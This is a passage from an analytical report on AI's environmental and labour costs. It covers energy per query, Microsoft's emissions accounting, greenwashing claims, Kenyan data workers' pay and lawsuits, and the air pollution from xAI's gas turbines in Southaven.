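OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours (Wh) in 2025, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for two minutes. Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt to its Gemini model, and Microsoft researchers estimated 0.34 Wh for very large models. The IEA, which collected these figures, thinks energy use per query has probably fallen since. Google reported that its energy per prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025.

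Google's published method counts the energy used by the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory that support them, machines on standby and cooling. It leaves out training, the internet connection and the user's device. The water figure covers only cooling, and Google lowers the carbon figure to account for its clean-power contracts. OpenAI published its figure in a blog post without explaining the method, so outsiders can't tell what an "average query" is or which of these items the figure includes.

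A median also doesn't reflect heavy use. Suppose 99 people each send a text prompt that takes 0.24 Wh, and one person gives an AI agent a long task that takes 50 Wh, about what the IEA estimates for an agent that reasons through several steps. The median is still 0.24 Wh, but the total is about 74 Wh, and the agent accounts for about two-thirds of it. The IEA's estimates for text and agents range from 0.05 Wh to 50 Wh, a factor of a thousand, and cover only the energy used by the graphics chips.

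Nevertheless, there is a strong case that an individual's text use has a small footprint. By OpenAI's figure, somebody who sends 20 prompts a day uses about 2.5 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour or two. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would need less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. But by the UN University's figures, a single complex AI video takes enough electricity to run a 10-watt bulb for 42 hours, so six videos use about as much as the year of text prompts.

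These small figures do not account for most of AI's electricity use. The UN University estimates that ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts use 383 gigawatt-hours a year. That is about 0.25 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The UN University also estimates that training accounts for only 10 to 20 per cent of AI's energy use, and running finished models for the rest. Training GPT-4 took between 50 and 70 gigawatt-hours, about as much as two months of ChatGPT prompts.

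The remainder must go to heavier or less visible work, such as video, agents, business software and the systems that rank search results. The IEA points out that no company that publishes per-prompt figures has given a comparable breakdown of what its planned data centres will do. Maitra and colleagues complained that per-prompt figures make AI's footprint look like the user's choice. For OpenAI, the public can at least multiply the energy per query by the number of queries, and the result suggests that ordinary chat does not account for most of the energy use.

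### How many developers disclose anything

Most developers publish even less than this. In *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), Sasha Luccioni and three co-authors examined model use on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many developers' models. In May 2025, 84 per cent of that use went to models whose developers had disclosed nothing about the models' environmental impact. OpenRouter's customers are mainly programmers, so the proportion may differ among the general public.

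The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, found that ten of the 13 companies it assessed disclosed none of the key information about environmental impact. The ten included OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google, even though Google had already released its well-publicised figure for Gemini prompts.

The theory of decoupling suggested that AI companies would measure their electricity use closely because they pay for it, but might not publish the results. Google's detailed figure for one prompt supports this, since Google could hardly have calculated it without good internal records. Companies' failure to publish now seems to be a bigger obstacle than any difficulty in measuring, at least for those that run their own data centres.

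### Efficiency and the rebound effect

A chatbot that needs half as much energy for each answer but gives three times as many answers uses 1.5 times as much energy in total (½ × 3), but the efficiency improvement may not have caused the increase. Suppose the chatbot started at 100 units of energy and its use would have doubled anyway. At that doubled use, it would have needed 200 units without the improvement and 100 with it. But cheaper answers attract more customers, so use triples instead and the total is 150. The improvement saves 50 units instead of the expected 100, so the rebound effect is 50 per cent. The improvement would have increased energy use, an outcome economists call the Jevons paradox, only if use had more than quadrupled.

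Recent growth in AI electricity use is consistent with a large rebound effect. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025. With an unchanged mix of tasks, that increase would imply about 15 times as many tasks, but much of the work shifted from short text answers to agents and video, which use more energy. Major model providers reported three times as many active users.

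Kaveh Madani, who led the UN University's investigation, argues that cheaper AI makes the overall footprint far bigger than the savings. UNRIC's summary doesn't estimate how much people would use AI if it had not become cheaper, and without that estimate nobody can tell a Jevons paradox from rapid growth that would have happened anyway. The IEA also uses the term without measuring the effect. The cause of the growth doesn't change the load on power stations and rivers, but it matters for policy. If efficiency causes the growth, better chips alone cannot solve the problem, and the UN University's proposals to limit answer length and image resolution become more important.

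### What the largest companies promised

Microsoft promised in 2020 to become carbon negative by 2030, which means removing more carbon from the air than it emits. By 2050 it intends to remove all the carbon it has ever emitted. OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026) describes this pledge as conflicting with the AI boom. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*, Microsoft's emissions rose from 16.2 million tonnes to 20.3 million in its 2025 financial year, leaving them about 58 per cent above their 2020 level.

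A year earlier, Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) gave the increase since 2020 as 23.4 per cent. It also reported long-term contracts to remove nearly 30 million tonnes of carbon. That equals about 18 months of the company's emissions at the latest rate, and the suppliers still have to deliver it.

*Microsoft’s AI expansion boosts carbon emissions 25% despite renewable progress* also gives increases of 18 per cent for Google and 16 per cent for Amazon in their latest reports, even though Google aims for net-zero emissions by 2030 and Amazon by 2040. Net zero means that any remaining emissions are balanced by removals. Amazon's total was already 68.25 million tonnes in 2024, a third more than in 2019, but it includes deliveries and packaging, so AI explains only part of it.

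Meta has the same 2030 target as Google and publishes more detail than the others. In 2024 it used 18.4 TWh of electricity, almost all of it in data centres. The grids that supplied this electricity emitted about 6 million tonnes to generate it. Meta's headline figure is much smaller because the company subtracts the clean power it has bought.

These pledges count against the theory that companies accept rules on efficiency but resist limits on totals. Microsoft voluntarily promised to be carbon negative, which limits a total. But Microsoft and Amazon made their promises before the boom in generative AI, and when the targets conflicted with growth, the companies kept building. So far, this gap between policy and result is a clearer case of decoupling than of greenwashing, since the companies published the figures that show it.

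Outsiders can now check slightly more of Microsoft's environmental reporting. According to its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report*, the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed specified information in one part of the company's data sheet, though a review involves less testing than an audit. Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* notes that Microsoft has also begun to publish electricity use and water withdrawals for individual sites. Local water authorities need these figures, which many of Microsoft's rivals do not publish.

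### Two ways to count Microsoft's electricity

Company emissions fall into three groups. Scope 1 covers fuel the company burns, and Scope 2 covers the electricity and heat it buys. Scope 3 covers emissions from its suppliers and customers, including those from making the steel and chips in a new data centre. The choice between location-based and market-based accounting affects Scope 2.

Microsoft used 29.8 TWh of electricity in its 2024 financial year. The local grids emitted about 0.33 tonnes per megawatt-hour on average, so its location-based emissions were almost 10 million tonnes. Its market-based emissions, which take clean-power contracts and certificates into account, were roughly 0.3 million tonnes, or about 2 per cent of its reported total of 16.2 million. The contracts and certificates therefore reduced the calculated emissions from electricity by about 97 per cent.

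Some of those contracts helped finance new wind and solar farms. Others were for unbundled certificates, which a company buys separately from the electricity. These certificates came from plants that already existed, and buying them does not change the plants' output, so the purchases may not reduce emissions at all. S&P Global (2026) reports that Microsoft paused these purchases in 2025 and that its market-based Scope 2 emissions then rose tenfold, to 13 per cent of the total.

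| Microsoft's emissions, in millions of tonnes | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and heat, market-based | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| All other emissions | 15.9 | 17.7 |
| Total as reported | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| Electricity and heat, location-based | 10.0 | About 12.3 |
| Total with location-based electricity | 25.8 | About 30.0 |

The location-based figures for 2025 are estimates based on the assumptions that emissions rose in line with Microsoft's electricity use and that the grids did not become cleaner. Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft's electricity use grew by 24 per cent.

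On these numbers, electricity accounts for more than half of the reported increase of 4.1 million tonnes, and most of that part is probably due to the missing certificates. ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* says that the company attributed the increase to both the certificates and its new data centres but did not say how much each contributed. Emissions from everything except electricity rose by about 11 per cent, which is a better measure of the building programme than the headline 25 per cent.

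Microsoft's decision to stop buying the certificates made its figures look worse but also made them more accurate, which suggests that the company cared about more than appearances. It says that it will put the money into contracts that add new clean power. The change also means that its earlier figures were too flattering. They followed accepted accounting rules, but a reader who didn't know those rules could have drawn a false conclusion from them.

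Contracts for new power can make a difference. The IEA finds that technology companies signed around 40 per cent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025. Data-centre companies' renewable contracts now equal almost half of the sector's consumption. But developers are also planning gas-fired plants beside data centres, mostly in the United States, and the IEA expects these to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030.

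### Testing a charge of greenwashing

*AI Greenwashing?* (Potasznik, 2026) compares statements by Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Meta about minerals, energy, water and pollution with press reports, research and the companies' own data. Potasznik concludes that all five companies fit, to some degree, a pattern called "Press Release Ethics", in which a company reassures the public and then quietly backtracks. Only Microsoft's energy use receives a neutral verdict.

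The best evidence concerns selective claims about products. Amazon advertised an e-reader with a battery made from 100 per cent recycled cobalt, but recycled material made up at most 18 per cent of the whole device. Google highlighted the recycled rare-earth elements in a watch's magnets, but disclosed in a footnote on page 117 that most of the magnets' weight was other material. Neither statement is false, but each presents the most flattering part of one product in a report about the whole company, which is greenwashing.

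Amazon has said that its data centres in northern Virginia "operate on" 100 per cent renewable power. According to a press investigation that Potasznik quotes, only 7 per cent of the state's grid power was renewable. Amazon relied on contracts with solar and wind farms that feed the grid. The claim makes sense under market-based accounting, but "operate on" suggests a physical supply that does not exist.

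Other parts of the argument are weaker. Altman wrote that an average query uses 0.000085 gallons of water, about a fifteenth of a teaspoon. Potasznik calls this figure "comically undercalculated" and replies that 800 million weekly users making one query a day each would use 68,000 gallons daily. But that total is just Altman's figure multiplied by 800 million, so it cannot show that his figure is too low.

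The total isn't alarming either. At the more recent figure of 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would use about 290 million litres a year, or roughly 1 per cent of the water Google consumed in 2024. Reasonable questions about Altman's figure are whether it includes water used at power stations, what kinds of query it averages, and how OpenAI measured it.

Potasznik also argues that Microsoft cannot have met its renewable energy pledge because its emissions rose between 2020 and 2025, but this does not follow. In 2024 nearly all of Microsoft's reported emissions came from sources other than electricity. A company could buy a megawatt-hour of wind power for every megawatt-hour it used and still emit more each year by building data centres from concrete and steel. A test of the pledge would compare the clean power Microsoft bought with the electricity it used, preferably for each grid and each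 hour, because solar power generated during the day does not supply servers at night.

Several details in Potasznik's paper need correction. Google stated that 72 per cent of its freshwater came from sources at low risk of scarcity. Potasznik infers that over a quarter came from high-risk areas, but the remainder could include medium-risk areas. The paper dates Google's earlier water use of 4.3 billion gallons to 2022, but the title of the article it cites gives 2021. It also quotes one source saying Amazon's emissions have tripled since 2019 and another putting the rise at 33 per cent.

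Google's environmental report does not contain the word "mineral", but this is weak evidence that the company abandoned its commitments on mining, because large companies often cover minerals in separate documents. A broken link on Meta's website is even weaker evidence, as Potasznik partly concedes.

More seriously, the paper treats a missed target as proof of an insincere promise. Microsoft may have meant what it said in 2020 and failed to foresee how much electricity AI would need. A statement is greenwashing only if it was misleading when the company made it, and the examples of the recycled battery and the Virginia data centres are much stronger evidence of that than rising emissions are. Courts and regulators have to make a similar distinction when they judge green advertising.

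### Whether AI reduces emissions elsewhere

Companies often answer criticism of AI's footprint by pointing to the emissions that AI can prevent. The best evidence that it could prevent a lot is the IEA's estimate that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules (around 3,600 TWh) of energy in 2035. That is about 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption, and nearly four times the electricity that all data centres may use in 2030. The uses include fine-tuning industrial processes and getting more capacity from existing power lines.

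This estimate describes what is possible if industries overcome the barriers to using AI, while the electricity forecast describes what the IEA expects. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier. Policies that promote AI in the energy sector cover less than half of global energy demand. The IEA also estimates that economic growth from AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving. AI also helps companies find and produce oil and gas.

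*The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), which the energy analyst Ketan Joshi wrote for a group of environmental organisations, examined 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited no evidence. The organisations that sponsored the report campaign against the AI industry's expansion. A claim without a citation can still be true, but a company that has measured a saving has good reason to publish the evidence.

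More importantly, Joshi argues that most of the claims concern older and smaller kinds of AI, such as systems that forecast wind power, while the growth in electricity use comes largely from generative AI. Joshi found no case in which a product such as Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot had produced a substantial, verified cut in emissions. A company that uses the success of a wind forecast to justify the electricity used by a video generator is crediting one system with the benefits of another. The distinction may become less sharp as general-purpose models take over more engineering and scientific work, but so far Joshi's objection to much of the publicity is fair.

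Academic research looks more favourable, with 82 per cent of environmental studies portraying AI's effects as positive, according to Luna Carmeno and colleagues. But most of the studies look at a particular application, and researchers usually choose applications they expect to help, such as smart electricity grids. Of the studies of particular applications, 92 per cent are positive, compared with 53 per cent of the few studies that consider wider effects such as the rebound effect.

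An engineer may be right that AI cut a factory's energy use by 5 per cent, but that figure alone doesn't establish a climate benefit. Someone also has to subtract the energy the AI used, check that the factory didn't just produce more, and ask whether a simpler program would have saved as much.

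## Reports on the workers who build AI systems and those managed by them

Evidence about data work comes mostly from the people who do it, many of whom have signed nondisclosure agreements. The best-documented cases are in Kenya, where workers have formed unions, taken part in research and filed lawsuits. Their accounts, along with a few outside checks, are good evidence that low pay and insecure contracts occur in the supply chains of leading AI companies and that some of the work involves traumatic material, but they can't reliably show how common these conditions are worldwide.

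### From the developer to the worker

A developer that needs a million images labelled often hires another company, either an outsourcing firm, which employs people in an office, or a crowdwork platform, which pays independent contractors for each task. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, gives an example of each: Sama, a San Francisco firm with offices in Nairobi, and Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Some contracts pass through further subsidiaries in India or the Philippines. Arends cites SOMO, a Dutch research group, which counted almost 500 companies that collect or label data for AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for this work.

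A developer's responsible AI policy usually stops applying at the first outsourcing contract, because the developer is buying a service from another company, which employs the workers. A supplier code can extend some of the developer's promises, but only as terms between the two companies. Workers are not a party to those terms and normally can't enforce them. Meta has said that it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks complaints against companies. When moderators in Nairobi sued, Meta denied that it was their employer.

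A developer can control much more of the work than its policy covers. Arends interviewed a Sama employee, identified by the pseudonym Grace, who worked nights training Meta's AI systems, including those in its smart glasses. Sama's software recorded her attendance, while Meta's system tracked everything from productivity to bathroom breaks. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that the glasses captured intimate footage, and Grace recalls that Meta emptied the work queues that night.

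In April, Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that rates employers, had put Sama's Kenyan workforce at over 3,000, so about a third of those jobs depended on one customer, Meta.

Linis-Dinco argues in *Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that outsourcing firms exist to absorb the legal and reputational risks of poor working conditions. These firms also recruit, train and supervise staff, so a developer can have ordinary commercial reasons for using them. Whatever the motive, a developer can influence how fast people work and when their jobs end, and still say that the workers' welfare is someone else's responsibility.

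Workers may struggle even to identify the companies above them in the supply chain. In a project with the Swiss non-profit Personaldata.io, five members of the African Content Moderators Union requested the personal data their employers held. One of the project's maps traces data from 39 African countries through subcontractors to clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Samsung. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) likewise uses the EU's data protection law to investigate moderators' jobs. Such requests can produce records that supplement workers' own accounts. They would be less necessary if developers published lists of their labelling contractors, as many clothing brands do with their factories.

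### What workers report about pay and health

WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) presents a survey that the wage-research organisation ran with the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group with 1,100 members. The 57 respondents were about 27 years old on average, and most had a bachelor's degree. For its assessment of Sama, Fairwork interviewed 32 people in Kenya and Uganda, prioritising current staff and those who had left within the past year.

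*I've Seen Enough* (2025), a study of moderation and mental health, includes an American sample of 19 content moderators and 26 technology support workers and data labellers. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* gives the pay that some of the Kenyan claimants reported to the Associated Press.

| Workers | Pay before tax, where stated | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Former Facebook moderators, Nairobi | 60,000 shillings ($414) a month | Some claimants' accounts, in ABC News |
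| Sama staff in Kenya from August 2025 | At least 30,805 shillings ($238) a month | Company salary floor, in Fairwork |
| Kenyan data workers, 2026 | 21,850 shillings a month for women and 26,107 for men, on average, from their main employer or platform | 57 survey answers, in WageIndicator |
| American content moderators | 58 per cent earned $90,000 a year or more | 19 people, in *I've Seen Enough* |

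Prices in Nairobi are much lower than in American cities, so the difference in living standards is smaller than the difference in dollar pay, but still large. Grace told Arends that after more than ten years at Sama, she earned about 30,000 shillings a month before tax, roughly the company's minimum salary.

The American sample also suggests that outsourcing alone does not explain low pay. Eleven of the 19 moderators earned at least $90,000, but only eight worked directly for a major technology company, so at least three earned that much through an outside vendor. Pay probably also depends on where people live and how easily an employer can replace them.

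Six in ten of WageIndicator's respondents found their work mentally exhausting, and nine in ten worried about their future. Women did an average of 20 unpaid hours a month, and 28 per cent of men reported unpaid tasks such as training, administration or dealing with potential clients. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or more than 50 a week. The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the exhaustion comes from data work in particular.

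Moderators face a more specific hazard, because the material they review may be distressing. The 19 American moderators spent an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images, and 17 of them dealt with material involving the physical or sexual abuse of children. One of the Kenyan claimants said that on the first day of the job they watched a video of five men being killed, and that nobody at the interview had warned them about such material.

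How far a worker's account can be generalised depends on what it describes. An account of a rule that covers everyone, such as contract length, is fairly good evidence about the whole workplace, especially if a document confirms it. An account of lasting distress shows that the job may be dangerous, but accounts from a few dozen volunteers can't establish what share of moderators suffer similarly. WageIndicator found its respondents through an association that campaigns for better conditions, during mass layoffs that probably increased the number who were worried. Claimants in a lawsuit also have money at stake.

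Other pressures keep bad experiences hidden. *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) describes an exit form, filed in court, that bars departing employees from disclosing information about the company for five years. Researchers could largely avoid both kinds of bias by drawing a random sample from the payroll, but they would need the employer's help. Sama did not approve Fairwork's request for a company-wide survey.

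The evidence from Kenya may also not apply to other countries. Sama is one of almost 500 companies in the business, and unusually, it invited outsiders to rate it. The Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which data workers research their own workplaces, has published accounts from several countries, including Venezuela and Germany. When people who have never met describe the same problem under different employers, it is less likely to be one manager's fault. But the project's contributors chose to take part, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how common a problem is either.

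### The Kenyan moderators' cases

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi. Sama fired him in 2019 after he led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise, according to MediaWell's summary of reporting by *TIME*. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists his allegations, including human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union-busting. Both companies have defended their employment practices.

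Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over companies incorporated in the United States and Ireland. Motaung's lawyers argued that Meta offered its products in Kenya and earned advertising revenue there. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case.

By then Sama was leaving content moderation. It said it would cut about 200 jobs and continue to label data for Meta, according to Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa*. Meta moved the moderation work to another contractor, Majorel. In March 2023 more than 180 moderators sued, alleging that their dismissal was unlawful and that Meta had told Majorel not to hire them.

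In this second case a judge treated Meta as the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used Facebook's software to review content. In interim orders in June 2023, the court told Sama to keep paying the moderators and called on Facebook to provide medical and psychiatric care. The judge's reasoning matters beyond Kenya because it bases responsibility on who controls the work as well as who is named in the contract. But the judge's view was preliminary, and a full trial could reverse it.

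The two sides entered mediation in August 2023, but it failed, and in December the court declined to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals, which allowed both cases to go to trial, but the trials did not begin. Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026) reports that the employment court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026.

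*FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (Capital Business, 2026) reports that in the latest ruling, in April 2026, the court summoned a Meta director for cross-examination about a sworn statement. The moderators dispute the statement's claims that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing them and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. The court also refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. These decisions are procedural. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved in November 2026. By then, four and a half years after Motaung sued, no court had decided whether the main allegations were true.

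Muthoni reports a new suit by 30 workers against the same two companies. One worker says he had to label sexual and violent material, some of it involving children, and that the work later included footage from Meta's smart glasses. The workers want the court to cancel their non-disclosure agreements and award each of them 100 million shillings. These claims are also untested. If they are true, Sama's staff were still exposed to such material after the company left content moderation, because training AI systems can involve it too.

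The litigation partly supports the defenders' argument that ordinary labour law can deal with harm from AI. Kenyan judges accepted that they could hear a case against a foreign developer and ordered help for the moderators before any trial. But a remedy that takes this long does little for workers who need treatment or rent money soon.

Fairwork reported in 2025 that Kenya's Parliament was considering a bill that could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour and human rights violations. Thirty-five technology workers went to court to stop it, and they say the president had announced he would change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits. A government that wants outsourcing jobs has a reason to regulate the companies that bring them leniently, which makes voluntary standards more important where the law is weak.

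### Voluntary labour standards and a test of one

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, publishes guidance for developers that buy data work, which it calls data enrichment. It advises them to pay more than the local living wage, pilot each task, choose suitable workers, give clear instructions and let workers communicate with the people who set the task. It makes sense to aim the guidance at developers because they set the budget and the deadline. But no outside inspector checks whether they follow it, so a developer can endorse the guidance without providing evidence of what workers are paid.

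Supplier codes have more force, because a developer can end its contract with a firm that breaks one. But the developer that enforces the code also benefits from a low price, and if it cancels the contract, the workers the code is supposed to protect may be the first to suffer. A better code would require the developer to help fix the problem before ending the contract, and to pay for an orderly closure if it still decides to end it.

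Fairwork's ratings are a stronger check. Sama calls itself a "responsible AI" company and is a certified B Corporation, a label for businesses that meet certain social and environmental standards. In 2023 it invited Fairwork to assess its East African offices. Fairwork initially gave it zero out of ten. Sama then supplied more evidence and made or promised 24 changes, which raised its score to five. It scored three in the second assessment in 2025.

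The four questions give a mixed verdict:

1. **Does the framework name the cost?** Yes. Fairwork covers pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation, and sets thresholds for each.
2. **Does it give someone a duty to act?** Only if the company accepts one. Sama faces no penalty beyond a bad score, and Fairwork's assessment gives Meta no duty at all.
3. **Do outsiders check the duty?** Yes, with interviews, company documents and external reviewers. But Sama did not grant access to its sites for the second assessment.
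4. **Does the framework reduce the cost?** Probably, to a limited extent.

Sama workers told Fairwork that they could go unpaid for overtime spent in meetings, on corrections and in compulsory wellness sessions. After Fairwork raised this, Sama changed its policy to count these activities as working time. The order of events suggests that the rating caused the change. Fairwork awarded Sama a point based on the new policy and the notice to staff, although payslips from the following months would be better proof that workers received the money.

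Sama has been less successful on pay. It raised its salary floors in August 2025 and says it follows the Anker method, a well-known way to calculate a living wage. But its calculation of food costs leaves out workers' dependants, so its living wage figure is below independent estimates. A purchasing manager who read only that Sama used a recognised method would not know about this omission.

Sama's score fell from five points to three partly because Fairwork applied a stricter test. In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for promises. In 2025 it counted only existing policies and practices, or promises that had led to concrete improvements, and it could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 earlier commitments. The lower score does not show that conditions got worse, because a missing point means only that Fairwork lacked sufficient evidence, and Fairwork found that some conditions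 had improved. The unconfirmed commitments are still a good example of possible decoupling, and Fairwork identified them only because it assessed Sama again.

Even a perfect Fairwork score would leave Sama's workers dependent on its customers. Fairwork gave Sama credit for making contracts last as long as the project, an improvement on short rolling contracts. But these contracts give workers little protection when the client can end the project, and the Meta project ended in April 2026.

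### Whether data work is better than the alternatives

Outsourcing firms and the governments that court them reply that data work provides jobs where young people badly need them. Some evidence supports this. Fairwork confirmed that Sama pays more than the legal minimum wage, and on time. In WageIndicator's survey, 94 per cent of women and 72 per cent of men earned at least the minimum for similar jobs, after adjustment for hours. Joan Kinyua, who leads the Data Labelers Association and used to label data herself, recalls that her pay was low "but at least I was earning something". The distress that followed Sama's layoffs also suggests that many workers had no better job to go to.

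The legal minimum is a poor benchmark, though. A fair comparison would be with what the same people could earn elsewhere. Most of WageIndicator's respondents had degrees, so for them that means other jobs for young graduates. Neither WageIndicator nor Fairwork makes this comparison, but WageIndicator did compare earnings with its Living Tariff, an estimate of what self-employed workers need to cover their living and working costs, including internet access and electricity. Only two in ten men and none of the women earned that much.

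Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years, says that employers outside the industry do not value the experience. Someone who takes a labelling job at 22 that pays slightly more than the alternatives may therefore be worse off by 30.

A job that is better than the alternatives can still be worse than it needs to be. Paying each of the 1,108 workers whom Sama laid off an extra $200 a month would have cost about $2.7 million a year. That would have nearly doubled the pay of those on the lowest salary, at a small cost for a company of Meta's size. The more serious objection is that buyers might move the work to a cheaper country. A higher wage at one firm in Nairobi might increase that risk, but a standard that applied to a developer's contractors everywhere would reduce it.

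The reply is a good argument against simply withdrawing the work, but it doesn't justify unpaid overtime or inadequate care for people who watch violent videos for a living.

### Workers managed by software

Algorithmic management affects far more people than data work does. *AI Systems at Work* (Karimova, 2026), a working paper for the International Labour Organization (ILO), examines its psychosocial risks, which are features of a job that can cause stress. These include a faster pace, unreachable targets, less freedom to make decisions, isolation from colleagues and constant surveillance. For example, workplace software such as Microsoft Teams can record when people are active, whom they call and how many meetings they attend. A manager who treats such data as a measure of effort may penalise somebody who was thinking or helping a customer in person.

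Karimova has fairly good evidence that these tools are widespread. In an OECD survey of 6,047 mid-level managers in six high-income countries, 74 per cent said that their firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate staff. Some of these tools may be simple. Eurofound's *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*, a literature review for an EU agency, counts rule-based programs as algorithmic management alongside AI that learns, because both can change working conditions.

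The evidence of harm is weaker because it comes from managers' concerns rather than measurements of workers' health. In the same OECD survey, 27 per cent of managers were concerned that workers' physical and mental health was often not adequately protected.

In an American survey of 1,273 workers, 46 per cent of those who said their productivity was monitored all the time agreed that they worked too fast, compared with 15 per cent of those whose productivity was never monitored electronically. Fifty-three per cent of the constantly monitored group felt anxious at work at least some of the time.

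The difference in pace is large, but the software may not have caused all of it. Warehouses and call centres tend to monitor their staff closely and were demanding places to work before they had AI. A stronger study would follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced a system, or compare similar sites that introduced it at different times. Karimova acknowledges that research is limited but still concludes that AI "is responsible for" problems with workload, trust and motivation, which is more than these surveys can support. The paper also deliberately leaves out the benefits of AI at work, such as robots that take over dangerous tasks, so it can't show whether workers are better or worse off overall.

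Data workers' accounts make the proposed causes more believable. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* cites testimony that moderators could lose pay for missing automated targets, even when the content was complex and unclear. The software counted a difficult decision about political violence the same way as an easy one.

Sama has since introduced an automated system that sets daily targets from a team's average performance. Fairwork describes it as a measure to keep expectations within normal working hours, and it may well be fairer than targets chosen by a manager. But if workers who fear for their jobs speed up to meet the target, the average will rise, and the next target may rise too. To check whether the system protects workers, an inspector would need several months of targets, hours and error rates, and permission to talk to the staff.

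## Case reports from communities near data centres

People who live near a data centre can hear it, attend hearings, sue, and talk about it without an employer's permission, so their disputes leave a long public record. Three well-documented disputes concern xAI's gas turbines in Mississippi, Google's water plans in Chile and a Microsoft-backed project in Kenya. The outcomes so far have depended on permits, courts, electricity supply and public money, and the rulings and press accounts don't describe a responsible AI policy as a factor.

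These cases are good evidence of how disputes unfold, but they can't reliably show how often data centres harm their neighbours, because journalists seldom write about a data centre that opens without complaint. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start from a complete list, such as every data centre that one state approved in one year.

### xAI's gas turbines in Southaven

In *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven*, the Mississippi Governor's Office announced a new data centre in the city and promised hundreds of permanent jobs and tax revenue for schools, police and parks. xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot and is now part of SpaceX, also bought a power plant site in Southaven to supply Colossus 2, a data centre just over the state line in Memphis, Tennessee.

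xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid could not deliver enough electricity as soon as the company wanted it. Waiting would have been expensive. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, Gaffney cites an estimate that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt of power.

xAI had done the same at its first Memphis site, where campaigners' thermal images showed more than 30 turbines running without permits. County officials said the turbines needed none, but later permitted 15, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. In Southaven, the state's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines were exempt too. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated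 its long-standing policy that such machines need permits. Southaven then had 27 turbines, and by July it had 69.

In March 2026 the regulator permitted 41 permanent turbines for the site, all with selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Construction fell behind schedule, and xAI kept using the temporary turbines, only 14 of which had SCR.

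### What satellites measured

The nearest official monitors for nitrogen dioxide, one of these gases, are about 25 kilometres away. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, used satellites instead. They compared nitrogen dioxide levels within five kilometres of the turbines with levels 10 to 20 kilometres away, then compared that difference in 2026 with the difference on the same days and hours in the two previous years. From April to July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines rose by about half.

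The turbines almost certainly caused the rise. It grew as xAI added turbines, it spread downwind, and it was strongest when the wind was weak. Two nearby power stations would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

About 116,000 people, 76 per cent of them Black, live in the area with the largest increase. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee, whose government did not authorise the turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from the emissions cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80 per cent of them outside Mississippi. They used a model because so few extra deaths would be impossible to detect in local records. The estimate excludes asthma and smog, and it nearly doubles if the model uses a more recent study of how particles affect health.

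A second satellite study, *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026), found much higher emissions. It measured the plume directly and corrected the result, because the same method underestimates emissions at power stations that have their own monitors.

| Basis of the figure | Nitrogen oxides, kg per hour |
|---|---|
| Limit in the permit for the 41 permanent turbines | 47 |
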